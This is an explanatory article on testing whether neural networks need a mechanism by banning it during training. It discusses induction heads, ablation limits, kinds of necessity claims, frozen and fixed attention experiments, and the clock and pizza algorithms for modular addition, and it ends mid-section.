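# Banning a mechanism during training to test whether a neural network needs it

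## What it means to ban a mechanism during training

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how trained neural networks compute their answers. Their findings are usually mechanisms, identifiable internal processes that each compute part of a network's answer. Finding a mechanism in a network that does a task well does not show whether the network could have done the task without it. Researchers can test this by training the network again under a ban, which is a constraint meant to keep that mechanism from forming or from being useful.

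In the much-discussed paper *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tracked 34 language models, the networks behind chatbots, through training. During a short period early in training, the models with more than one layer developed induction heads, small components that continue a repeated sequence the way it went before. In the same period, these models became much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part, an ability known as in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that induction heads account for most in-context learning, even in large models. Does in-context learning need induction heads, or do the two merely develop at the same time?

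### Weights, loss and attention

A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers called weights. A language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The loss scores that prediction as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, measured in nats. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and it grows as the probability falls.

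Training lowers the average loss by gradient descent. For each batch of text, the computer calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This typically repeats for many thousands of steps. Nobody specifies the network's mechanisms. A mechanism forms because the small steps that built it lowered the loss at the time, but it may no longer be useful by the end of training.

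Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the usual vocabulary for their internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a running vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, where it stays unless a later layer deletes it. Some layers, called MLPs, work on each token's vector separately. Attention heads move information from one token to another. A head computes a query from the current token's vector, and a key and a value from the vector of every token up to that point. It then adds up the values, giving more weight to tokens whose keys better match the query, and writes the result into the current token's stream. A circuit is a group of such components that together carry out one recognisable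 computation.

### An induction head, step by step

Take the sequence A B C D A. An induction head makes B the likely next token, because B followed A last time.

In a two-layer transformer, the mechanism starts with a previous-token head in the first layer. At each position, this head attends to the token immediately before and copies its identity into the current position's vector. If the sequence begins A B C, the vector at the second position then separately encodes the current token, B, and the previous token, A. The vector at the third position encodes C and B, and later positions follow the same pattern.

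The induction head is in the second layer. At the final A, its query encodes the token A. Its keys come from the part of each vector that the previous-token head wrote, so each key encodes the token before its own position. The query for A therefore matches the key at position two, where the token is B. The head attends to that position, copies B, and raises the probability of B as the next token. Elhage and colleagues describe these shifted keys as the central trick.

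The rule works for any A and B, even random tokens. Olsson and colleagues use this to define an induction head as a head that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and makes that token more likely. The rule can also lead to wrong predictions. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears, and models that had just acquired induction heads became worse at predicting "Potter" there.

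A one-layer transformer cannot build this circuit, because heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot use each other's output. But a model can get the same behaviour in another way. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a second version, in which the earlier head retrieves the position of the previous A and the induction head attends to the position after it. A ban on previous-token heads would not prevent that version.

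### The evidence from timing

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This gap was less than 0.15 nats before roughly 2.5 billion tokens of training and rose to about 0.4 by roughly 5 billion. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, about one and a half times the probability at position 500 that it gives at position 50. The gap then stayed about the same for the rest of training and was similar across model sizes. It never grew much in one-layer models, which didn't form induction heads.

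Olsson and colleagues listed an alternative to their own explanation for this regular coincidence. During that window, the models may acquire a more general ability to make heads in different layers work together, which would produce induction heads and many other circuits at once. The changes would appear together under either explanation, so watching more models train in the ordinary way does little to separate the two, and researchers have to intervene in training.

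### Ablation and its blind spots

Researchers usually interfere with a mechanism by ablation, which means removing or overwriting a component of an already trained network to see what breaks. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) zeroes the outputs of the most induction-like 2 per cent of heads in each layer, then does the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads for comparison. Ablation suits the field's habits because, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026), most circuit analysis examines a single model, and often a single saved snapshot of it.

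Olsson and colleagues got their strongest evidence from ablations. In small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. The researchers considered the results of the same experiment only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they had no ablations for their full-scale models.

Ablation removes a component from a network that has already been trained, so the other components, which developed while it was present, can't adjust to its absence. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) argued against relying on ablation for this reason in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, a study in which they suppressed attention heads that follow grammatical relations during training. A component may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It formed early and no longer helps the network, but other components may have adapted to it so closely that removing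 it still does damage. Suppose an early head writes a vector into the residual stream and a later component learns to subtract that vector, so the two cancel out. If the head is deleted, the later component still subtracts the vector, which corrupts the stream and raises the loss. The experimenter then wrongly concludes that the network relied on the head. Chen and colleagues presented vestigial components as a possibility, which leaves open how common they are.

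Neuroscientists have run into the same problem. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing immediately, whereas a permanent lesion causes only a temporary deficit. The difference arises because sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits. Ablation can also understate a component's importance, because later components partly compensate for deleted attention heads, by an amount that varies from input to input.

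Deleting a head amounts to setting its output weights to zero, so the ablated network is one of the many networks that obey a ban on that head. The best network in that set must have a loss at least as low, so the increase in loss from ablation is an upper limit on the increase the ban must cause. The limit may be very loose, because the ablated network was not chosen for its performance. A harmless ablation proves that a solution (a setting of the weights that meets a stated performance threshold on a stated task) exists without the head. It doesn't show whether gradient descent could have found one if the head had never been available. Chen and colleagues also note that test-time interventions don't establish what the network needed while it was learning.

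That gap matters for induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ablated heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They measured in-context learning as few-shot accuracy, where the prompt gives ten worked examples of a task and then a new case to answer. This accuracy depended mainly on function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples illustrate. Some heads do both jobs to some degree. When they spared the strongest function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion weights hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. On the older measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models, so part of the disagreement with the 2022 hypothesis is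 about the definition of in-context learning.

Few-shot learning in large models may need induction heads to develop, even if those heads contribute little to it in the finished model. In the seven models whose training snapshots Yin and Steinhardt examined, induction heads emerged at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had behaved as induction heads earlier in training, but no induction heads had earlier behaved as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Ablating heads in the finished model cannot test this, and they name removing induction heads during training as a next step.

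### Training without the mechanism

Banning a mechanism makes it unavailable to the network during training. In the simplest design, the ban applies from the first step, so every other component develops without the mechanism, and gradient descent is free to build something else. Researchers can impose a ban through the architecture, the loss or the gradients. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) used the loss, excluding from it the tokens that an induction head could predict. Any ban requires at least one new training run, and the result applies to a different network from the one that prompted the question.

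A network trained under a ban can perform as well as an ordinary one, reach that performance later, or fail. Each outcome has more than one possible explanation. Equal performance suggests rerouting, meaning that the network learned another way to do what the banned mechanism did. But performance could also be equal because the ban leaked and the mechanism formed in an altered shape, or because the mechanism was vestigial and nothing had to replace it. A delay suggests that a solution is harder to find under the ban, but a constraint that reduces the network's capacity can also slow learning, whatever mechanism it targets.

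Failure to learn under a ban is the easiest outcome to over-interpret. It only means that training failed within a budget, the experimenter's limit on steps, runs and tuning, and the constraint may have removed more than intended. For example, limiting a transformer to one layer completely bans the ordinary induction circuit, and in-context learning hardly develops. But it also bans every other circuit that needs two attention layers, and Olsson and colleagues conceded that one-layer models might differ from deeper ones in many ways.

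Olsson and colleagues then supplied the missing ingredient with a "smeared key" design, in which each head's key at position j becomes a blend of two neighbouring keys, s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁, and each head learns its own value of s between 0 and 1. The blend gives a single layer the information about the preceding token that an induction head requires. One-layer models with smeared keys did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is much stronger evidence that the missing ingredient explains the one-layer failure than the failure alone. Olsson and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, but acknowledged that other mechanisms might also contribute in larger models.

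## Stating the claim and choosing where to place the ban

Whether in-context learning needs induction heads depends partly on what "needs" means. In logic, a necessary condition is the "then" part of a true "if-then" statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example that if someone opened a locked front door without violence, they used the key. For networks, the matching statement is "if a network does the task, it contains the mechanism". This statement is incomplete until someone specifies which networks it covers.

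Biologists have also argued over the word "necessary". Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, objected that researchers borrow the phrase "necessary and sufficient" carelessly from formal logic and draw wrong conclusions from it, especially in neuroscience. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that geneticists use it as shorthand for the results of different kinds of experiment. Shorthand works only if readers know which experiment it refers to, and interpretability researchers write "necessary" both after ablations and after training runs with a mechanism banned. Switching to "indispensable", which Yoshihara and Yoshihara prefer according to The Transmitter, wouldn't help much, because it is just as vague about which networks it covers.

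### Four claims

Suppose researchers have fixed an architecture, a task and a performance threshold. Let S be the set of solutions, and let M(θ) mean that a network with weights θ contains the mechanism. Let R be a class of training runs, each with a budget of B steps for simplicity, and let θᵣ(t) be the weights of run r after t steps. "Necessary" can then mean at least four things.

| Claim | Statement | With its quantifiers |
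|---|---|---|
| Reliance | This trained network uses the mechanism. | None: it concerns one network, θ₀ |
| Every-solution | Every solution in this architecture contains the mechanism. | For all θ in S: M(θ) |
| Search | No run in the class reaches a solution without the mechanism within the budget. | For all r in R and all t ≤ B: if θᵣ(t) is in S, then M(θᵣ(t)) |
| Stepping-stone | Every run in the class that reaches a solution within the budget has the mechanism at some stage, even if it later disappears. | For all r in R and all t ≤ B: if θᵣ(t) is in S, then M(θᵣ(s)) for some s ≤ t |

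A reliance claim may not carry over even to a network with the same architecture and training task. Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, silenced the same motion-sensitive cell types in 50 separately trained models of the fruit fly's visual system. In 40 of them, the silenced model reproduced the intact model's output on at most two of eight test clips. In two others it still did so on at least six. (Silencing these cells also removed some of the inputs to the models' output stage, so the damage may not all come from the motion circuit.)

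The every-solution claim is about which weight settings exist, whether or not training could find them. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, developed a statistical counterpart for input variables. They define a model's reliance on a variable as its loss with that variable scrambled, divided by its ordinary loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. They then take the lowest and highest reliance among all models in a class that perform nearly as well as a reference model. If even the lowest value is well above 1, every good model relies on the variable. Fisher and colleagues could compute this range for linear and kernel models but left neural networks as an open problem. Training under a ban is a rough way to search for the minimum. Any network it finds puts an upper limit on that minimum, but a failed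 search puts no limit on it.

For the search claim, researchers have to specify the class of runs: the optimiser, the data, the learning rates, any ban, and the range of seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, so different seeds give independent runs. The every-solution claim implies the search claim for every class and budget, but the reverse doesn't hold, because there may be solutions without the mechanism that gradient descent rarely or never finds.

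The search claim in turn implies the stepping-stone claim, which allows the mechanism to disappear before training ends. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found a likely case in image classifiers. Class-selective neurons respond mainly to one category of image. Ablating them in the finished networks did less damage than ablating random neurons, which suggests that they hardly matter by then. But penalising selectivity from the start of training significantly reduced accuracy, whereas penalising it from the fifth pass through the data onwards made little difference. This is good evidence that early selectivity helps, but it does not establish the full stepping-stone claim, because the networks penalised from the start still learned, though less well.

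### What success and failure imply

Suppose a banned run reaches a solution, and a manipulation check (a measurement of whether the ban suppressed its target mechanism) finds the mechanism absent. That one network is a counterexample to the every-solution claim. It also refutes the search claim for the run's class, at any budget at least as large as the run's. If the ban held from the first step and the researchers checked throughout, the run also refutes the stepping-stone claim for that class and budget.

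If the class R contains only ordinary training runs, a network that succeeds under a ban is not a counterexample to the claim, because ordinary training may still produce the mechanism every time.

Failure under a ban proves neither the every-solution claim nor the search claim, because the researchers tried only some of the possible runs. If R consists of exactly the runs they tried, failure does prove the search claim, but few people would care about a claim that narrow. Even if 45 per cent of seeds would succeed under the ban, a test of five seeds would still produce five failures about one time in twenty, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05.

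More seeds don't help if every run stops too early. In *Mode Dynamics* (2026), an experiment on an induction task deleted chosen directions from every gradient and stopped training at step 10,000, so it leaves open whether the suppressed networks would eventually have recovered. The training data can matter as much as the number of steps. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether a small language model could memorise a passage while its attention weights were frozen. It couldn't when the passage appeared once in every 50,000 training examples, but when the passage appeared once in every 10,000, it memorised 40 tokens on average, about 80 per cent as many as a model with all its weights trainable. The same paper suggests that MLP layers are "strictly necessary" for memorisation because runs with frozen MLP weights failed, but runs with frozen attention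 weights had also failed until the passage appeared more often.

Chen and colleagues likewise concluded that grammar-following attention is necessary for grammatical ability, because their models failed to acquire the ability when a penalty suppressed that attention. Their results are averages over three seeds and extend to 300,000 training steps. They support a search claim about that penalty and training recipe, but are weak evidence for anything broader.

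Whether training under the ban succeeds or fails doesn't settle whether the original network relies on the mechanism. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer attention-only transformers to label an image after seeing two labelled examples. Late in training, the networks combined remembered labels with the labels in the prompt. On a test of this strategy, removing the first layer's contribution to the second layer's keys cut accuracy from 98.7 per cent to 57.5 per cent, where guessing gives 50, so the trained network clearly relied on its first layer. Yet a one-layer model could learn the same strategy. Such a model is equivalent to a two-layer network whose first layer outputs nothing, so the strategy doesn't require the first layer, even in the original architecture.

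### A small worked example

A hypothetical network estimates a room's temperature from two thermometers that always agree. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the readings, so it is exactly right when w₁ + w₂ = 1. The error is e = 1 − w₁ − w₂, and any weights with e between −0.1 and 0.1 count as a solution. The mechanism is reading the first thermometer, and it counts as present when w₁ is above 0.1. Both weights start at zero. With suitably scaled readings and a learning rate of 0.1, each step of gradient descent adds 0.1e to every weight that is free to change.

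In ordinary training both weights grow together, and each step multiplies the error by 0.8. The network reaches a solution at step 11, with both weights at about 0.46. Setting w₁ to zero at that point raises the error from 0.09 to 0.54, so the reliance claim is true of this network.

If we hold w₁ at zero from the start, only w₂ can grow, each step multiplies the error by 0.9, and the network reaches a solution at step 22. The every-solution claim is therefore false. The search claim for this training is true with a budget of 15 steps and false with a budget of 30. An experimenter who stopped at step 15 would have seen a failure and might have concluded that the first thermometer was necessary. The 30-step run also refutes the stepping-stone claim, because the network reached a solution without the mechanism ever appearing.

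The timing of the ban affects which claims a successful run can count against. Suppose the experimenter lets ordinary training run for 11 steps, then sets w₁ to zero and holds it there. The network recovers by step 28, and its final weights are again a counterexample to the every-solution claim. But w₁ was well above 0.1 before the ban began, so this run is no evidence against the stepping-stone claim.

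### Proving an every-solution claim

A claim about every solution needs a mathematical proof, because it covers weight settings that no training run will reach. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves such a claim about attention sinks. An attention head has a sink when it places nearly all its attention on one fixed position, usually the first token, regardless of the text. In Ran-Milo's task, a network must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a trigger token and zero everywhere else. Softmax, the standard formula for attention, makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the head must attend to something even when it should output zero.

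The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that a one-layer network has almost no error but places substantial attention on ordinary tokens at non-trigger positions. Its output at those positions must be close to zero, so its value weights must shrink the tokens' vectors almost to nothing. When the trigger appears, the network then cannot recover the vectors it is supposed to average. So for any chosen sink strength and any fraction of inputs, however small, there is an error level below which every one-layer softmax network has a sink at least that strong at the non-trigger positions, except on at most that fraction of inputs. For deeper networks, Ran-Milo proved only that at least one layer must have a sink at some non-trigger position.

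Ran-Milo also constructed a network that does the task perfectly without a sink, using ReLU attention, whose weights needn't add up to 1. If a researcher banned sinks by switching to ReLU attention, training would succeed, but the theorem about softmax networks would still be true. A success refutes the every-solution claim only for architectures that could contain the successful network.

A proof can also establish that a ban leaves no solution. Researchers had already found it hard to train one-layer transformers on the induction task, and Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) showed why in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. In their proof, Alice knows k bits of a sequence, and Bob knows which of those bits the network has to retrieve. If a one-layer transformer could always retrieve the right bit, Alice could send Bob a summary of her half of the attention calculation,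 and Bob could complete the calculation to get the answer. But Alice doesn't know which bit Bob needs, so her summary must contain at least k bits. The summary's length grows with the product of the number of heads, the vector size and the numerical precision, so that product must grow in proportion to the length of the sequence. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector size and precision that grows only logarithmically.

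The theorem assumes that each key depends on a single token and its position. Smeared keys, which blend two neighbouring tokens, break that assumption, so the success of one-layer models with smeared keys doesn't conflict with it.

### Defining the mechanism before training

All these verdicts depend on the test for whether the mechanism is present, and a researcher who chooses the test after seeing the results can choose one that gives the verdict they want. Dhawan found small sets of cell types that preserved the fly models' direction tuning, and examined six of them more closely. Dhawan then added a check on response strength, reporting that it was a later addition, and only two of the six were above the threshold. Researchers therefore need to set the measurement and its threshold before they start the training runs with the ban.

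A structural definition identifies a mechanism by its form inside the network, such as an attention pattern. Şahin and colleagues give each head a prefix-matching score. They show the model a sequence of s random tokens twice and calculate

score = (1/(s − 1)) · Σᵢ A(s + i, i + 1), for i from 1 to s − 1,

where A(s + i, i + 1) is the attention that the i-th token of the second copy gives to the token that followed it in the first copy. In their ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads scored above 80 per cent at some point in training. In the model trained under their ban, one did.

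A functional definition identifies a mechanism by what it does, for example anything that copies the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Şahin and colleagues also checked what the heads did with the tokens they attended to. Of the ten heads with the highest scores in the banned model, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. If the threshold is low enough to include those six, a structural definition counts them as induction heads, and they appear to have formed despite the ban. A functional definition excludes them, so for those heads the ban appears to have worked. Olsson and colleagues' definition also excludes them, because it requires both the attention pattern and the copying.

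Conversely, a ban on the token-level attention pattern could pass a structural check while a good deal of copying continued by another route. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy whole words or phrases rather than single tokens. When they ablated the token-level induction heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word.

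The claim that every solution uses a mechanism can become empty if the mechanism's functional definition is too broad. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) specifies an induction head purely by its inputs and outputs. On that definition, every network that does the induction task contains an induction head, and no experiment could show otherwise. A very narrow structural definition makes the claim too easy to refute, because almost any rerouting would count as a counterexample, even a trivial variation on the same circuit.

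Researchers also need to decide whether to ban the presence of something or its use. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the example of a résumé-screening network, which may represent an applicant's gender internally without using it to make a decision. They also test for a concept at several levels, from reusing the original detector to training a new, more flexible one, because the original detector may miss a concept that the network now encodes differently.

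### Hard bans, soft bans and where to put them

A hard ban makes the targeted operation impossible, while a soft ban leaves the mechanism possible but penalises it or removes the reward for it. In Fel and colleagues' formulation, a constraint minimises the task loss R(θ) subject to ω(θ) ≤ ε, where ω(θ) is the amount of unwanted behaviour. A penalty minimises R(θ) + λω(θ), and a finite λ need not enforce the constraint. Chen and colleagues used a penalty, adding to the ordinary loss λ times the attention between grammatically related words, summed over the sentence.

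The thermometer network shows how a soft ban can fail to settle a question that a hard ban would settle. The soft ban adds a penalty of ½w₁² to the loss instead of holding w₁ at zero. Early in training, the error outweighs the penalty, and w₁ climbs to 0.29 by step 8. It then declines as the other weight takes over, dropping below 0.1 at step 39, when the network solves the task without the mechanism. This refutes the every-solution claim but not the stepping-stone claim, because the mechanism formed along the way.

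Hard bans often block more than the mechanism being tested, as limiting a transformer to one layer does. A ban may also be hard only for the weights or directions it targets, so the network might still form the mechanism by changing others. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze all the query and key weights at their random starting values, but induction heads formed anyway because the vectors feeding into those weights could still change.

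| Kind of ban | Example | What it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed architecture (hard) | Ran-Milo replaces softmax with ReLU attention | The ability to carry out an operation | Whether the original architecture has a solution without the mechanism; whether the change blocked other operations too |
| Frozen weights (hard for those weights) | Dong and colleagues freeze query and key weights | The ability to adjust those weights | The mechanism may form through other weights, and frozen weights keep doing whatever they already did |
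| Penalty in the loss (soft) | Chen and colleagues penalise grammar-following attention | The incentive, by adding a cost | The mechanism may survive weakly or appear for a while; the penalty may also disrupt other learning |
| Masked training targets (soft) | Şahin and colleagues exclude tokens that induction could predict | The incentive, by withdrawing the reward | The mechanism may form because it helps with other tokens; masking also withdraws other training signal |
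| Projected activations or gradients (hard for the chosen directions) | *Mode Dynamics* deletes directions from gradients; Fel and colleagues test deletions from activations | One representation, or one set of directions for learning | The same information may reappear in other directions or in a nonlinear form |

A projection, the operation behind the last kind of ban, deletes chosen directions from a vector and leaves the rest unchanged. Applied to gradients, it restricts how the weights can move during training but doesn't alter the finished network's calculation. The same is true of frozen weights, penalties and masked targets. Each of these bans produces a network with the original architecture, so a success counts directly against the every-solution claim for that architecture. Changing the architecture or projecting activations does alter the calculation. A success then counts against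 the original claim only if the original network could do the same calculation with some setting of its weights, as when a two-layer network imitates a one-layer one.

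## Bans built into the architecture: frozen and fixed attention

An induction head has to select which earlier token to attend to, so one way to ban it is to design a network that cannot make that selection. Dong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with three restricted versions. Their networks formed induction heads even with frozen query and key weights.

- Frozen-QK keeps every head's query and key weights at their random starting values and trains everything else.
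- Frozen-MLP keeps the MLP weights at their random starting values and trains everything else, including attention.
- MixiT, short for "Mixing Transformer", replaces the attention pattern with a fixed table of random numbers. How much position 9 takes from position 4 is then the same for every text.

Two of the tests normally require induction heads. In the retrieval task, the prompt lists up to 30 random key-value pairs and ends with one of the keys, and the network must give its value. The k-hop task chains the induction step up to 16 times. In the sequence a d c a d a, the first hop from the final a leads to d, which followed the previous a, and the second leads to c, which followed the previous d. Dong and colleagues also trained the networks to predict ordinary text from Wikipedia (Wikitext) and from educational web pages (Fineweb-edu). They tuned each version separately.

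| Model | k-hop accuracy | Retrieval accuracy | Wikitext log perplexity | Fineweb-edu log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.99% | 100% | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Frozen-MLP | 99.89% | 100% | – | – |
| Frozen-QK | 96.73% | 97.01% | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| MixiT | 48.58% | 11.24% | 3.73 | 4.08 |

Log perplexity is the average loss per token, so lower is better. The probability Frozen-QK assigns to the correct token is, on a geometric average, about 90 per cent of the standard model's on Fineweb-edu and about 75 per cent on Wikitext. For MixiT, the figures are 36 and 39 per cent. Frozen-QK's retrieval accuracy also falls sooner than the standard model's as the number of pairs grows. But Frozen-QK processed 24 per cent more training examples per second because it has fewer weights to update.

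### Why Frozen-QK does not ban induction heads

Leaving position encodings aside, the attention score between a token at position i and an earlier token at position j is

score = hᵢᵀ B hⱼ, where B = W_Qᵀ W_K / √d.

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the two tokens' current vectors, W_Q and W_K are the query and key weights, and d is the size of the head. Freezing the query and key weights fixes B, but training can still change hᵢ and hⱼ through the token embeddings (the vectors that tokens start with), the MLP layers and the value weights of earlier heads.

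Suppose the network has to match a final token A with the position after an earlier A. Let u be the vector of the final A, and let v be the tag that a previous-token head writes at the position after the earlier A. In ordinary training, gradient descent can adjust B until uᵀBv is large. With B frozen, it can adjust the tag instead. If the earlier head writes v = Bᵀu, the score is uᵀBBᵀu, the squared length of Bᵀu, which is positive for practically any random B. A different token, with vector u′, gets the score (Bᵀu′)·(Bᵀu), which is usually close to zero because unrelated vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Training only has to find a tag that overlaps enough with Bᵀu.

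The previous-token head can form in a similar way. These networks use rotary position encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position, so attention scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. A frozen head keeps this dependence, and training can adjust the incoming vectors until the preceding token gets the highest score. Dong and colleagues show a trained Frozen-QK model in which a first-layer head attends to the previous token and a second-layer head retrieves the right answer.

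Frozen-QK's success shows that the standard architecture can solve these tasks accurately without trained query and key weights. It isn't evidence about whether the tasks need induction heads, because those heads still formed. Dong and colleagues also proved that a single layer with enough frozen random heads can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the tokens so far. This is consistent with the proof by Sanford and colleagues that one-layer transformers need to be very large to do the induction task, because the new theorem doesn't limit the number of heads.

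### What MixiT's failure supports

MixiT does ban induction heads, since its attention can't respond to the text. Dong and colleagues concluded from its failures that retrieval and good language modelling need learned, input-dependent attention.

The best evidence for this is that the failures are selective. MixiT scored 100 per cent on adding ten-digit numbers, where the standard model scored 98.58, and it was slightly ahead on judging whether brackets balance and whether a review is positive. In a separate test, deliberately small models had to memorise 262,144 random associations. MixiT got 67 per cent right and Frozen-MLP got 19 per cent, although Frozen-MLP did better on retrieval. So MixiT can learn other tasks, but on retrieval it seems to have learned almost nothing about which value belongs to which key. It scored 11 per cent there, while picking a value from the prompt at random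 would score about 13 per cent, since each prompt contained between 1 and 30 pairs.

But "need" is too strong if it means that no solution exists. Dong and colleagues argue that MixiT can't approximate the induction function because its attention step is linear in the input. That is true of the attention step, but the trained MLP layers after it are not linear. MixiT scored 100 per cent on addition modulo 599, which no purely linear network could do. A large enough MixiT could also solve the retrieval task. There are finitely many prompts, and a random mixture of the tokens almost always gives each prompt its own vector at the last position. A wide enough MLP could map each of these vectors to the right answer. Such a network would be a huge lookup table, and gradient descent would be unlikely to find it. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that networks of this size and design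 don't learn retrieval within this training budget.

MixiT also differs from a standard transformer in several ways besides ignoring the input.

- Its patterns are random as well as fixed. A standard head can learn to attend to the previous token in every text, which requires no response to the content. MixiT can't learn even that.
- It has a different position encoding. Rotary encodings act on queries and keys, which MixiT lacks, so Dong and colleagues gave it a trainable vector for each position. Its random weights also make the link between positions 8 and 9 unlike the link between positions 9 and 10, so whatever it learns about neighbouring tokens in one place doesn't carry over to another. That matters little in addition, where the digits always sit in the same places, and a lot in retrieval.
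- It has no softmax. A softmax head can put nearly all its weight on one token and copy it cleanly. A MixiT head mostly passes on each token's own vector, plus small positive and negative amounts of the others.
- It depends more on the number of heads, because each head adds another random pattern for the MLP layers to draw on. On ten-digit addition, MixiT got 34.70 per cent with 16 heads, while its best configuration had 64. The k-hop search allowed only 8 heads, and the language-modelling search at most 16.

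To isolate the effect of ignoring the input, researchers would need a network that keeps softmax and learns its attention patterns, but uses the same patterns for every text. If that network also failed at retrieval, the case for input-dependent attention would be much stronger, though separate controls would be needed to check whether it might have succeeded with other settings. Dong and colleagues propose using MixiT's score as a litmus test for whether a task requires reasoning about the context. The test is easier to interpret when MixiT succeeds, because any task it learns can be done without input-dependent attention.

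### Clock and pizza

Modular addition, one of the tasks MixiT solved, is the standard example of a network computing its answer differently when its attention is fixed. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. With p = 12, this works like a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on the task with p = 59.

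Many of these networks place the numbers around a circle, with the number a at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k, and a network usually has several circles with different values of k. The clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in a transformer with ordinary attention, adds the two angles using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

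The network then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. The trigonometric identities require the network to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Attention can do this because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the input.

Fixed attention can only add the two vectors or average them. The pizza algorithm starts from that average, which is the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers on the circle:

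midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

On a clock face, the pairs 12 and 1, 10 and 3, and 6 and 7 all add up to 1. The midpoint of 12 and 1 is near the rim. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is in the same direction from the centre, but only about a quarter of the way out. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side. All three lie on a single line through the centre, and each possible sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The lines divide the disc into slices, hence the name.

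To do this, the network has to treat opposite sides of the centre alike, for which it uses absolute values. An MLP can easily compute these, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then turns the midpoint's direction into the angle of the sum. The score for candidate c comes out as

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

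This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. When a and b are nearly opposite each other, the factor is close to zero and the algorithm barely distinguishes between the answers. On a clock face, for example, 3 and 9 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, though their sums differ. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, because numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

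Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the learned attention a network could use. They replaced each attention matrix M with αM + (1 − α)J, where J is a matrix of ones and α, the attention rate, runs from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). Networks with a low α mostly learned the pizza algorithm and networks with a high α mostly learned the clock algorithm, with a sharp transition in between. In wider networks the transition came at a higher α.

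### Telling the two algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues used three main measurements, which they illustrated on one network with constant attention and one with ordinary attention.

Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly an output score responds to a small change in the first number's vector and the same change in the second's. It is the average cosine similarity between the two gradients, and it was 99.37 per cent with constant attention and 33.36 per cent with ordinary attention. This is weaker evidence for the pizza algorithm than it looks, because constant attention adds the two vectors together. The architecture therefore forces the symmetry, apart from a direct connection that carries the second number's own vector forward. A high value mostly confirms that the ban took effect.

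Distance irrelevance looks for the extra factor in the pizza's score. The researchers take the network's score for the correct answer on every pair and calculate

q = (average standard deviation among pairs with the same difference a − b) / (standard deviation among all pairs).

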